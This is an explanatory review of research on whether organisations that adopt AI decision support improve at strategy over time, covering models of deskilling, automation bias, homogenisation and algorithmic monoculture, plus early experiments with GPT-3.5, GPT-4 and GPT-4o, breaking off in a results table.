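# Do organisations that adopt AI decision support get better at strategy over time?

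## What it would mean for an organisation to get better at strategy

AI decision support is software that predicts, ranks, drafts or recommends while a person or group makes the final decision. One example is a program that forecasts a retailer's sales. Another is a large language model (LLM) that a planning team asks for the weak points of a proposed merger. LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer in text. Firms, armed forces and forecasting teams now use these tools on questions of long-term direction. Whether their judgement on those questions improves in the years after adoption depends a good deal on what "strategy" and "improve" mean.

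### Strategy and organisational learning

Strategy means choices about long-term direction that commit resources, are hard to reverse, and produce late and noisy results. A grocery chain can reverse a change in the price of milk the next week, but if it sells its city-centre shops to build warehouses for home delivery, it cannot quickly undo the sale, and it will take several years to tell whether it chose well.

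Scholars differ slightly on what makes a decision strategic. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *Assessing Key Dimensions of Strategic Decisions*, identify strategic decisions by their links to other decisions made at the same time, to the actions of other actors, and to future decisions. Van den Steen (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides the other choices. Under either account, a decision isn't strategic just because a senior person makes it.

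Strategic foresight is the ability to predict which course of action or venture will turn out better. Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, treats it as the core requirement of strategy in his contribution to the printed debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). Foresight is only part of strategy, because someone must first think of the courses of action, but researchers can score it.

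Organisational learning is lasting change in what an organisation knows and does as a result of experience, held in people, routines and tools. Argote (2011) writes in *Organizational learning research* that most researchers accept a definition close to this, and adds that the knowledge must be stored where colleagues can reach it even after the person who acquired it has left. Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that it is stored mainly in routines, which can preserve a lesson after the events behind it are forgotten. Staff may follow a rule against bidding for foreign companies without knowing which failed bid led to it.

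AI makes the definition harder to apply. When a supplier releases a better model, a firm's recommendations may improve immediately even though the firm has learned nothing. The firm itself learns if its planners log every recommendation they overrule, check how things turned out and change when they defer to the software. *Organizational Learning Lens* (2026) raises the concern that learning is becoming detached from people, routines and processes, and asks whether intelligent technology deprives organisations of their own intelligence.

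### Why strategy is hard to learn

Factory work shows how organisations learn when they get plenty of practice. Levitt and March describe research on aircraft production in which labour cost fell with the number of airframes built, roughly as C_n = C_1 × n^(−a). C_1 is the labour cost of the first airframe, C_n is that of the nth, and the constant a determines how quickly the cost falls. With a at 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the cost by about a fifth. A plant has doubled its output three times by its eighth airframe. A firm that makes one large acquisition every three years needs twenty-one years to get from its first to its eighth, and by then the industry and most of the managers have changed.

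*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations draw lessons from very little history when their members need to agree on an interpretation as well as get it right. *Learning Strategic Representations* (Heshmati and Csaszar, 2023) sets out the sceptical case that strategic problems are so novel, uncertain and complex that there is seldom enough data to learn the best decision, and that any feedback is late and noisy.

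Much of the noise is luck. *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* models firms that start out identical and whose resources or costs then drift at random. Some of them stay more profitable than others for long periods with no difference in skill, because random walks tend to produce long leads, just as whoever gets ahead in a long series of coin tosses often stays ahead for most of it. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared US companies from 1965 to 2008 with a chance process in which a firm's next performance percentile depends only on its present one, with fixed probabilities. More companies stayed at the top than that process would produce, so luck does not explain all lasting success. But the chance process still produced lucky winners often enough to fool many observers. A few good years after a firm buys an AI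 system are therefore weak evidence that the system improved its strategy.

An organisation also never sees the results of the options it rejected. A chain that keeps its city-centre shops finds out how the shops fared, but not how the warehouses would have done. By contrast, a forecaster who puts a 30% chance on an election result finds out what happened whatever number she gave. Board members can also disagree about the result they do see. Levitt and March point out that targets shift, that groups within an organisation judge the same outcome differently, and that new leaders tend to view past results less favourably than their predecessors did. In very good times, almost any routine looks like a success. They call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results.

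Experience can make this worse. In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo (2005) argues that experience builds confidence as well as competence, and that an organisation falls into a "confidence trap" when its confidence grows faster. He tested this on US bank mergers and found that a merger performed worse when managers rated their earlier acquisitions as more successful. Zollo concedes that this result alone could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good run tends to be followed by more ordinary results. He therefore also tested whether the link strengthened as banks made more acquisitions, and it did. The link was weaker in banks with more varied experience and in banks that systematically wrote down what they had learned. This is evidence about strategy, though not about AI, and it is a reason to distrust managers' ratings of their own progress.

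Improvement is still possible. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, organisations rarely learn effectively from rare events, but they gain a good deal when they work at it. Heshmati and Csaszar had 2,269 business students judge the strategies of real companies from video cases, before and after a core strategy course, and compared their predictions with what happened to the companies. The predictions were more accurate after the course. The students had nothing at stake and did not have to invent the options, so the task only resembles strategy. But researchers could use the same method to measure foresight before and after a change such as the adoption of an AI system.

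### Three outcomes that can move apart

A study that overcame these obstacles would still have to choose what to measure. It could measure assisted performance, which is how well people decide with the AI available, unaided performance, which is how well the same people decide without it, or variety, which is how much organisations differ in the ideas they consider and the choices they make.

A hypothetical planning team at a grocery chain looks at 100 pairs of possible ventures each year and picks the one in each pair that it expects to do better. Other companies eventually try all of the ventures, so the team's picks can be checked. Before the team has any AI, it gets 60 pairs right. Three years after adoption, it gets 74 right with the tool on and 52 with it off. Its main rival has bought the same tool, and seven of the ten initiatives in the team's plan now also appear in the rival's,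 up from three.

The team seems to have got better at strategy if the tool is always available. If the tool is missing for a share p of decisions, the team's average score is 74 − 22p, which stays above the old 60 until p passes 14/22, or about 64%. A fall in unaided skill can therefore be acceptable. But this calculation treats all decisions alike, and the tool may well be least useful on the unprecedented question where most of the money is at stake. A team that scores 52 alone, hardly better than a coin toss, is also badly placed to notice when a fluent recommendation is wrong. The team's score also leaves out the overlap with the rival. Both chains may correctly pick the better town for a new depot, and both lose money there because the town has room for only one.

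Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by relying on a tool. The drop from 60 to 52 is deskilling if reliance on the tool caused it, but the team might instead have lost its two best planners. Automation bias occurs while people are using a tool, when they follow its advice although other available evidence shows it is wrong, or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. An example would be the team opening a depot in a town because the software ranked it first, even though a local manager had reported that the only bridge into the town was about to close. Skilled people can make this mistake too, so automation bias does not require deskilling.

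Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of ideas or choices across people or organisations. This is different from the objection, which Csaszar attributes to Jay Barney and others, that a tool everyone can buy gives nobody a lasting advantage. Csaszar replies that the internet was open to a great many firms in 1995, and Amazon and Google still built durable positions from it. Rivals can share a tool without homogenisation as long as their choices don't become more alike.

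Variety matters inside a single organisation as well. Exploration means trying unfamiliar options, and exploitation means refining and repeating those already known to work. March, in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, observes that exploring slows improvement at existing skills, while growing skill at existing procedures makes experiments with others less attractive. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which an organisation does well enough with an inferior procedure that it never gets enough practice with a better one. AI advice could push an organisation towards either exploration or exploitation, and formal models of skill loss and lock-in show when each would happen.

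### How deep the reasoning goes, and who decides

The risks depend on which part of the work an organisation hands over. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the journal issue containing the debate of the same title, separates what a system can do from how much discretion it gets. The levels used to classify self-driving cars combine the two. The essay's scale of reasoning extends Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which distinguishes observed associations, interventions and counterfactuals.

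| Level of reasoning | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting | What will happen if X continues? | Adjusting stock and hiring to projected demand |
| 2. Effects of familiar actions | What happens if we do X? | Estimating what more marketing would do for sales |
| 3. Effects of novel actions | What would happen if we did Y instead? | Apple reasoning from its success with its own phone chips to chips for its laptops |
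| 4. New causal models | What model would make Z possible? | Sam Walton composing Walmart as a new geographic pattern that solved a supply problem |

Moving from forecasting to predicting the effects of actions is a bigger step than it may seem. In the essay's example, analysts at the delivery company DoorDash might see that customers with discount coupons buy more and conclude that the firm should hand out coupons freely. A closer analysis shows that coupons change the behaviour of only some customers, so a narrow offer is enough. Relevant data become scarcer at the higher levels, and at the top level most of the data do not exist until somebody pays to launch the strategy.

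The four tiers of delegation correspond to stages in a strategist's career. As an analyst, AI scans markets and summarises what competitors are doing. As an associate, it proposes options and scenarios within a frame that people have set. As a unit manager, it carries out recurring decisions, such as price changes, within explicit limits. As a chief executive, it proposes or enacts mergers and changes of business model. AI decision support covers the analyst and associate tiers, while a system at the unit manager tier acts on its own within its limits. In principle, a task at any level of reasoning can be delegated at any tier.

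Csaszar and colleagues expect AI to enter strategy first where people can measure its performance, even if the reasoning there is shallow. They argue that organisations grant discretion on the basis of a track record, which requires credible and repeated scoring, limits on the damage an error can do, a definition of "good" that does not invite gaming, and somebody to answer for the result. They point to algorithmic trading, where competition moved decisions to machines quite quickly once an accepted metric showed that the machines did better. Their forecast rests on this analogy, and trading is close to the most favourable case they could have chosen, since they acknowledge that strategy has slower feedback, less clear causes and vaguer goals. The forecast is still plausible, and if it is right, it will skew the evidence, because long records of AI use will build up first on tasks with quick,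 clear scores. People already find those tasks easiest to learn from, and findings from them may not apply to decisions such as mergers.

Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, denies in the debate that AI can do strategy at all. He imagines an LLM trained on all the scientific text available in 1633. Its output would describe Galileo's sun-centred astronomy as delusional, because its training text did. Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from the past, and that software can make up for weak judgement by generating and testing enormous numbers of options. Felin's example has less force against a system that searches and checks than against a model that restates its training text. Whichever of them is right, an organisation's own judgement may improve or worsen after years of taking such advice.

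### What each kind of evidence can show

*AI-human learning systems* (2025) notes that most research has looked at individuals doing isolated tasks. Long studies are scarce, so studying change over years requires combining study designs that each capture part of it.

Formal models can show that decline is possible under stated assumptions, but not how common it is. A single-session experiment can show that AI changed the quality of decisions that day, but not how that quality changes over time. To detect deskilling, researchers need to let people use a tool repeatedly, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. Company records cover real strategy over months or years, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, so early adopters that perform well may already have been better run.

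Chess and Go players leave long records of moves that a strong program can grade one by one. Company boards have no comparable record of their decisions, and they don't work within fixed rules as players do. Doctors and other professionals use AI with real stakes, but mostly on recurring cases whose answers can be checked. Forecasting teams are scored on the probabilities they give to real events, which tests their foresight without requiring them to commit resources. Military exercises come closer to command under pressure but are still simulations. Accident inquiries start from a disaster, so they can trace how deference to a machine did harm but not how often it does. Homogenisation cannot be seen in a single firm, so researchers have to compare many at once. Surveys reach the managers who make strategy, but they record what those managers believe about their own improvement, and Zollo's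 study of bank mergers gives good reason to doubt such beliefs.

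## Models of how AI advice changes skill and search

The models below show what would have to be true for an organisation's judgement to get worse while its results still look good. Most describe ordinary office work or hiring, and only a few deal with strategy.

### Why an organisation learns from members who disagree

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (James March, 1991) simulates an organisation with fifty members. The world consists of thirty facts, each either +1 or −1, and every member starts with a random belief, or none, about each fact. The organisation also has a "code" of official beliefs, built into its rules and procedures, which starts out neutral on every fact. In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on a fact has a fixed probability of switching to the code's position. The code shifts towards the majority view among members who hold more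 correct beliefs than the code contains. Nobody checks a belief against the world, so knowledge improves only through copying.

Copying makes people more accurate but also more alike. Once members' beliefs match the organisation's code on every fact, learning stops and any shared errors become permanent. March found that organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code slowly, because the code can improve only by drawing on people whose beliefs differ from it. If a new recruit is right about something but gives up the belief in her first week, nobody else can learn it from her. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Fast learners received most of the benefit even though slow learners supplied most of it, so nobody had a personal reason to be slow.

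Agreement was more dangerous when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without staff turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of guesswork, because an organisation in full agreement could not correct itself. Accuracy did not collapse when each member had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but their different beliefs were occasionally better.

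This simulation includes no AI, but an adviser that every planner consults before forming a view would plausibly have the same effect as very fast adoption of the code. Suppose one planner at a grocery chain suspects that rural customers would pay for delivery, asks the firm's AI system, reads a sensible paragraph about low population density and drops the idea. The chain then loses the one belief that could have corrected its own. The analogy is imperfect because an LLM also brings in information that no member had. A badly informed firm could gain a great deal from that information before the loss of disagreement began to hurt it.

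A second model in the same article concerns competition. When a firm has a single rival and results follow a bell curve, a higher average always improves its chance of winning. With many rivals, the spread of its results matters too, because winning usually takes an exceptional result. The best of a hundred rivals will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above their average. A firm with the same average and spread as the rest has about 6 chances in 1,000 of beating that score. If better analysis raises its average by 0.3 standard deviations but narrows its spread by 30%, the chance drops to less than 1 in 1,000. March suggested that computer-based decision technology would often have this effect, because extra data and analysis tend to make decisions more reliable faster than they make them better. The firm also becomes less likely to come last, which may be what its owners want.

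Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, apply similar concerns to modern software. They argue, without equations, that organisations learn richly because people develop varied ways of acting as they deal with the world around them, and that machine learning can reduce that variety. Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a firm with 100 applicants for a job. A statistical model can pick the five best in seconds, but it picks those who resemble past successes and misses an excellent candidate who doesn't fit the pattern. The firm also loses the knowledge of context and of why things work that staff would have gained by reading the applications themselves. He expects the result to be "learning myopia", an excessive focus on the here and now.

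The argument is about software that replaces human decisions, so it applies less strongly to decision support, where people still choose. Balasubramanian also notes that the research did not consider generative AI. He grants that such tools may absorb more human knowledge, but maintains that in many contexts people are still better at noticing mistakes and considering a wider range of options. That comparison depends on the quality of the software, which has improved a great deal since he wrote. But even an excellent system reduces variety if everybody defers to it, so the point about variety does not depend on software quality in the same way.

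### Output now against skill later

March's members learn by copying. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, start instead from practice: people keep a skill by using it, and AI takes over some of the use. Both authors are at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and they motivate the model with reports of fading skill among cancer specialists and programmers. It follows one worker and whoever decides how much AI she uses. Her output at any moment is

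output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here u is the share of the work she gives to the AI, from 0 to 1, and S is her skill, measured as what she would produce without the AI. The first part is the work she still does herself, and the second is what the AI adds. Alpha (α) is the gain anyone would get from the tool, however inexperienced. Beta (β) sets the additional gain that grows with skill, because experts ask better questions and reject bad answers. Gamma (γ) makes each further bit of delegation less useful than the last, because she delegates the easiest tasks first.

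Skill changes according to a second equation:

rate of change of S = κ × [S_max × (1 − u) − S]

S_max is the worker's full potential, and kappa (κ) is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she hands half of her work to the AI, her skill gradually moves towards half of that potential.

Alpha and beta are properties of a way of working, not of a product. When people draft reports from a template, alpha is high and beta is low, so a senior partner gets little more from the tool than a first-year associate does. Caosun and Aral place client strategy work at the opposite end, where the model alone provides little but a veteran who knows what to ask gets a lot. Progress in AI may already have changed which tasks belong at each end, but the distinction holds either way.

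The simplest case has beta equal to 1, which makes the net gain from AI the same at every skill level. Output is then S + αu − γu². The decision-maker balances today's gain against the future output lost along with the skill, discounted at a yearly rate δ (delta). The best level of use is

u = [α − κ × S_max / (δ + κ)] / (2γ)

With gamma at 1, kappa at 0.3, delta at 0.1 and full skill at 1, the fraction in the bracket is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. AI is worth adopting only when alpha exceeds 0.75, and use, u, is then (α − 0.75)/2. In the long run skill settles at 1 − u and output at 1 + u(α − 1 − u). This exceeds the old output of 1 only if α − 1 is greater than u, which requires alpha above 1.25. When alpha is between 0.75 and 1.25, a fully informed decision-maker adopts the tool and the worker eventually produces less than before.

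At an alpha of 1, AI use is 0.125. Output jumps from 1 to about 1.11, then falls as skill declines, dropping below 1 after roughly seven years and settling near 0.98. Nobody has made a mistake, because at a discount rate of 10% a year the early gains exceed the later losses by about 16% of one year's normal output. At an alpha of 1.5, output settles at about 1.05 and the worker's unaided skill falls to 0.625, so there is a lasting improvement in assisted performance alongside deskilling.

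Impatience changes these results a good deal. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay for three years. In their example, with alpha at 0.8 and beta at 1.3, the manager chooses nearly twice as much AI use as the worker would (0.26 against 0.14), which leaves the worker with 14% less skill. The figures below are for the simpler case with beta at 1.

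| Alpha | Discount rate | AI use | Output at adoption | Long-run output | Long-run unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.875 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The short-term manager gets the better first-year result in both cases. With alpha at 1, output stays at or above its old level for about four and a half years after adoption, and he has left by the time it falls below. With alpha at 1.5, his choice turns a lasting gain into a slight loss. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker, judged by her own discount rate, would have been better off without the AI. The second row of the table is such a case, by a small margin. A worker who sets her own AI use can never be in the trap, because she could always have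 chosen zero. Caosun and Aral note that shareholders with a long view can also be in the worker's position when managers with a short view choose how to deploy the tool.

Starting skill matters when beta is below 1. Beginners gain most from the tool, so they use it most and lose the practice that would have made them less dependent on it, while experts barely use it and keep improving. If this feedback is strong enough, the workforce splits permanently. In the paper's illustration, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 end with no skill and those who start above it reach 5. That threshold applies to a decision-maker who considers only today's output. At the paper's discount rate of 0.1, a complete beginner would do better to practise without AI, which yields 25 in discounted output, than to hand over everything permanently, which yields 15. At a rate of 0.33, handing over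 everything is better, yielding about 4.5 compared with 3.5 for practice. The split in this example therefore comes from impatience at least as much as from the tool.

When beta is above 1, the feedback corrects itself because skilled people use the AI more, lose some skill, and then use it less. This is reassuring if strategy work has a high beta. The likely value of kappa is less reassuring. Strategists get few decisions to practise on and learn the results late, which suggests a low kappa, meaning that they learn slowly and are slow to recover lost skill. If kappa is 0.1 instead of 0.3 and the rest of the simple case is unchanged, the range of alpha that leads to long-run loss widens from between 0.75 and 1.25 to between 0.5 and 1.5.

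The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that using AI always displaces practice and never provides it. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that people may gain new skills, such as judging AI output, as old ones fade. They hold alpha and beta fixed, but better AI models raise alpha, and if alpha is high enough, the lost skill is not worth keeping. Beta may fall over the same period if users stop engaging with the tool's output.

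### Whether anyone keeps checking

In that model the AI is never wrong. James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor, three professors at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, have built a model of a tool that sometimes is, and two of them explain it in the school's *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. The problem arises when the tool is moderately reliable, because workers are tempted to pass on its output unchecked when somebody else bears most of the consequences of an error. People do check a tool they know is poor, and a near-perfect tool needs little checking.

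In a hypothetical case, checking an AI-drafted report takes an analyst effort that she values at $20, and a check always finds and fixes any error. An error that gets through costs her firm $1,000. The firm cannot see whether she checked, so it pays a bonus for every report that turns out right. If 60% of drafts are right to begin with, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so a $50 bonus is enough to persuade her to check. At 80% the bonus has to be $100, and at 85% about $133. At 90% it would have to be $200, but unchecked errors would cost the firm only $100 a report on average, so the firm stops paying her to check. As drafts improve from 60% to 85% right, the firm's cost per report more than doubles. In the Tuck model, a better AI can also lower profits in the middle range, because the firm must spend more to keep people attentive.

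An analyst who stops checking the AI's advice slowly loses the ability to check it, which makes the choice harder to reverse. According to the Tuck School of Business discussion, this decline happens faster in complex work, where firms tend towards either mostly non-experts who rely on the AI or experts who stay fully engaged. Shumsky adds that making skills easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people assume they can catch up later. Caosun and Aral view retraining more favourably, since faster recovery narrows the range in which their model produces a loss. The difference seems to arise because the worker in the Tuck model decides whether to pay attention, whereas Caosun and Aral's model has no separate decision about attention.

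*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to make and build skill through that effort. It finds that more AI help can reduce output in two ways. The first is that people lose skill over time. The second can happen without any loss of skill. If a tool becomes more helpful when it works but fails just as often, people may cut their effort so much that they lose more output from the failures than they gain from the improvement. Models with different equations give similar warnings, which is mildly reassuring, but the warnings about skill all assume that people build it through effort and that AI tends to replace that effort. If this assumption is wrong for strategists, none of the warnings about skill would hold for them.

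Dirk Lindebaum, a management scholar at the University of Bath, and three colleagues, including Balasubramanian, question part of that premise. They write about "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers acquire through experience, reflection and dealing with people. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), they expect AI to weaken this wisdom when managers under intense time pressure use the tool as a shortcut. These managers stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose the ability to do so. AI can also strengthen practical wisdom when managers use it to challenge their assumptions and test their reasoning. Lindebaum and his colleagues think this is more likely where managers know they will have to justify their decisions.

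According to this theory, AI systems often struggle to explain their answers, so an accountable manager has to work out her own explanation, and that effort builds judgement. This benefit seems fragile, because if a system supplies a fluent explanation, sound or not, the manager can repeat it to her board and may never make the effort. Accountability could still help if the board asks questions that the supplied explanation does not cover. The theory addresses the judgement that strategy needs more directly than the models of output do, but it is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of practical wisdom.

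### Advice that is right about everything the firm tries

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) models an industry in which firms hand the choice of business model to software that learns from results. This goes beyond decision support, but it sets human skill aside and so isolates what happens to search. Each firm's private AI agent has a large catalogue of business models. The agent predicts how each would perform, picks one, sees the result and updates its predictions. The industry ends up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's predictions are accurate for the choices it makes, and each choice is the best available given the agent's beliefs. Its beliefs about the other business models may be wrong, and they are never corrected because the agent sees results only for the models it chooses.

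In an invented example, a grocery chain's agent predicts a profit of 10 from collection points and 8 from small shops with their own bakeries. Collection points do earn 10. The bakery shops would have earned 14, but the agent never picks them, so it never finds out. An auditor who compares the agent's forecasts with results will find it accurate every year. An adviser's record on checkable predictions would normally justify trust in it, but that record does not reveal this failure.

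In the model, new business models become rare long before the agents have exhausted the catalogue. People can restart the search by adding a business model to the catalogue, which Neshenko and Ryall call expanding the frame. A single addition can disrupt the whole equilibrium. But the equilibrium can be very profitable, in which case managers rationally leave it alone. This resembles Levitt and March's competency trap, except that managers here may have the means to escape and good financial reasons not to.

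The result depends on agents choosing what looks best on present evidence. An agent that set aside part of its budget for doubtful options would eventually test the bakery shops. Computer scientists have studied rules for this extensively. Some rank options by how good they might plausibly be, which moves poorly understood options up the ranking. Such rules are harder to apply to strategy because tests are expensive. A streaming service can show one viewer an unpromising film at almost no cost, but a grocery chain has to build the bakery shops to test them.

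### Many firms with one adviser

Neshenko and Ryall give each firm its own agent. Firms that buy the same agent face a further problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses it with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, there is a level of accuracy, somewhat above that of the staff, at which each firm chooses the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

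This happens because of the firm that hires second. If both firms use the same list, the second firm gets the second name on it. If it makes its own ranking instead, it gets its first choice unless its rival has already hired that person, and the first name on a ranking is on average a better bet than the second. A modestly more accurate list does not make up for losing this independent ranking. Each firm still prefers the algorithm, because a more accurate list gets it a better hire when it goes first, and the harm falls on its rival, which has to pick from a weaker pool. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

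The loss from sharing a list is small in the examples that quantify it. It is about 4% in an example with three candidates, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the conditions. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference, and under another, with fifteen candidates, the second firm does better with the shared list than with an equally accurate one of its own. If an algorithm is far more accurate than the staff, it is still worth having.

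Sharing an AI adviser can also make firms more likely to all be wrong at once, even when it raises their average accuracy. Suppose ten firms must each judge whether a new market will grow. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, seven are right on average and all ten are wrong with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 times in a million. If all ten instead follow one adviser that is right 80% of the time, the average rises to eight, but all ten are wrong 20% of the time.

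The figure of 6 in a million is so low mainly because it assumes that the firms' errors are independent. Suppose the available evidence misleads every firm on one question in ten, and each firm is right about 78% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but all ten are now wrong together about 10% of the time, even without a shared adviser. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) press this objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Managers share a culture, common biases and much of their information, so the fair comparison is between one adviser and a set of people who already make many of the same mistakes. Raghavan also co-wrote the paper with the original result.

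They also argue that the damage has a limit when firms can look for other information. In a general version of the hiring problem, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as what self-interested firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a bound on the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in its hiring market. A shared adviser can also draw on many independent judgements. If the ten firms pooled their separate 70% forecasts and went with the majority, tossing a coin for ties, they would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the adviser. Hedden and Raghavan found the same ordering when they simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates: a pooled ranking did best, separate rankings came close behind, and a single shared ranking did worst. They admit that such pooling may be impractical, because someone still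 has to produce the separate judgements. Firms that have let their analysts' skills fade would have less to pool.

Hedden and Raghavan also prove a more worrying result about exploration, which is that over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than several separate ones to leave society wrong about which option is best. In their model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates, each taking whichever has the better record so far. An unlucky early run in a shared record can put everybody off the better option for good, whereas if several groups each see only their own results, at least one is more likely to persist with it. Even a minority who ignore the advice can prevent this, because they keep producing evidence about the neglected option. A manager who overrules a good system for a poor reason may therefore hurt her own firm's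 results but help everyone else learn.

Two firms cannot employ the same person, so some firms have to try candidates further down the list. Most strategies have no such limit, and ten grocery chains can all choose the same plan. They would then share the market, which gives each a reason to look for a different plan. Hedden and Raghavan expect this kind of competition to limit the harm. It may not always do so, because managers who are comfortable with their profits, like those Neshenko and Ryall describe, may not look for alternatives.

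### Predictions that could fail

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Prediction that researchers could test |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* | The organisation learns only from members who differ from it | Firms whose staff form views before consulting the AI correct shared errors sooner |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Software narrows the range of routines | Teams that substitute software for judgement have fewer distinct ways of handling similar cases |
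| Caosun and Aral | AI use displaces practice | Unaided performance falls, most of all under managers with short horizons |
| Tuck School of Business | Workers do not bear the full cost of errors | Checking declines as a tool improves, unless rewards for it rise |
| University of Bath | Accountability makes managers think through AI advice | Managers who must justify decisions keep or improve their unaided judgement |
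| Neshenko and Ryall | Agents see results only for what they choose | Forecasts become more accurate while firms try fewer new business models |
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | Separate judgements have independent errors | A slightly better shared tool raises each user's accuracy but lowers the group's average result |

Caosun and Aral propose several tests. During an AI service outage, researchers could compare heavy users' work with their own earlier work and with that of colleagues who rely on AI less. A stronger test would be for a firm to randomly vary how intensively staff use AI, then test them without it at the start and every six months afterwards. The firm could also give some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year targets. The model predicts heavier AI use and more skill loss in the short-term group, but only where the tool is near the range that produces long-run loss.

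These tests suit work that people do every week. A board makes too few strategic decisions for a six-monthly test, so researchers would need a substitute such as Heshmati and Csaszar's prediction task. The lock-in model is hard to test for a different reason, which is that evidence about an untried business model exists only if somebody outside the equilibrium tries it. A firm could test this for itself by paying for a few trials of options that its software ranks low, but the model implies that the firms with the best results have the least reason to do so.

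## Experiments on strategic judgement in a single session

In the models of skill loss, a tool's long-term effect depends on how much it improves decisions when it is first adopted. Experiments lasting an hour or two can measure that initial effect. Most of the tasks below only resemble strategy, because participants don't commit a firm's money and live with the result.

### Early trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

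*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition to test whether an LLM could write and assess business strategies. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) summarises the results. Evaluators rated business plans edited by GPT-3.5 higher than the human versions by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a median plan to about the 56th percentile. GPT-3.5's scores for start-up strategies had a correlation of 0.52 with those of expert judges. However, the model and the experts may have made the same mistakes, and nobody compared either set of scores with how the start-ups later performed.

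Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On ordinary consulting tasks, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked over 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The researchers also set a business case beyond what GPT-4 did well, which required consultants to make sense of messy data about one firm. On this case, the GPT-4 users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation. Fortune (2023) reported a 23% loss on business problem solving, which is presumably the same result in relative terms. If so, a little over 80% of the consultants without AI got the case right.

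According to Allen and McDonald, the GPT-4 users also finished this case faster and got higher marks for how they wrote up their recommendations. A partner who judged the memos by their quality would have concluded the tool was helping. This case was the closest of the trial's tasks to strategy, though it had a known right answer, unlike a real merger decision.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues later ran a trial with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which GPT-4 raised experts' ratings of product ideas by 0.37 standard deviations. These results are outdated as measurements of AI, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far weaker than current models. The finding that consultants were willing to accept a wrong answer may be less outdated, because that willingness depends on people as well as on the model.

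### Managers with an LLM at their side

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026) measured foresight against real outcomes. The researchers recruited 410 people online who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy, and analysed the responses of 348. Each participant watched pitch videos for two start-ups from Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products in advance, then listed the pros and cons of each and picked the likelier success. One start-up, which made a water-filter bottle, raised its money, shipped on time and got its product into ordinary shops. The other, which made a charging and storage device for power sockets, did none of these. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and gave some a limit of three minutes per start-up.

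| | Correct picks without the LLM | Correct picks with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% of 87 people | 66% of 85 people |
| Three minutes per start-up | 54% of 105 people | 65% of 71 people |

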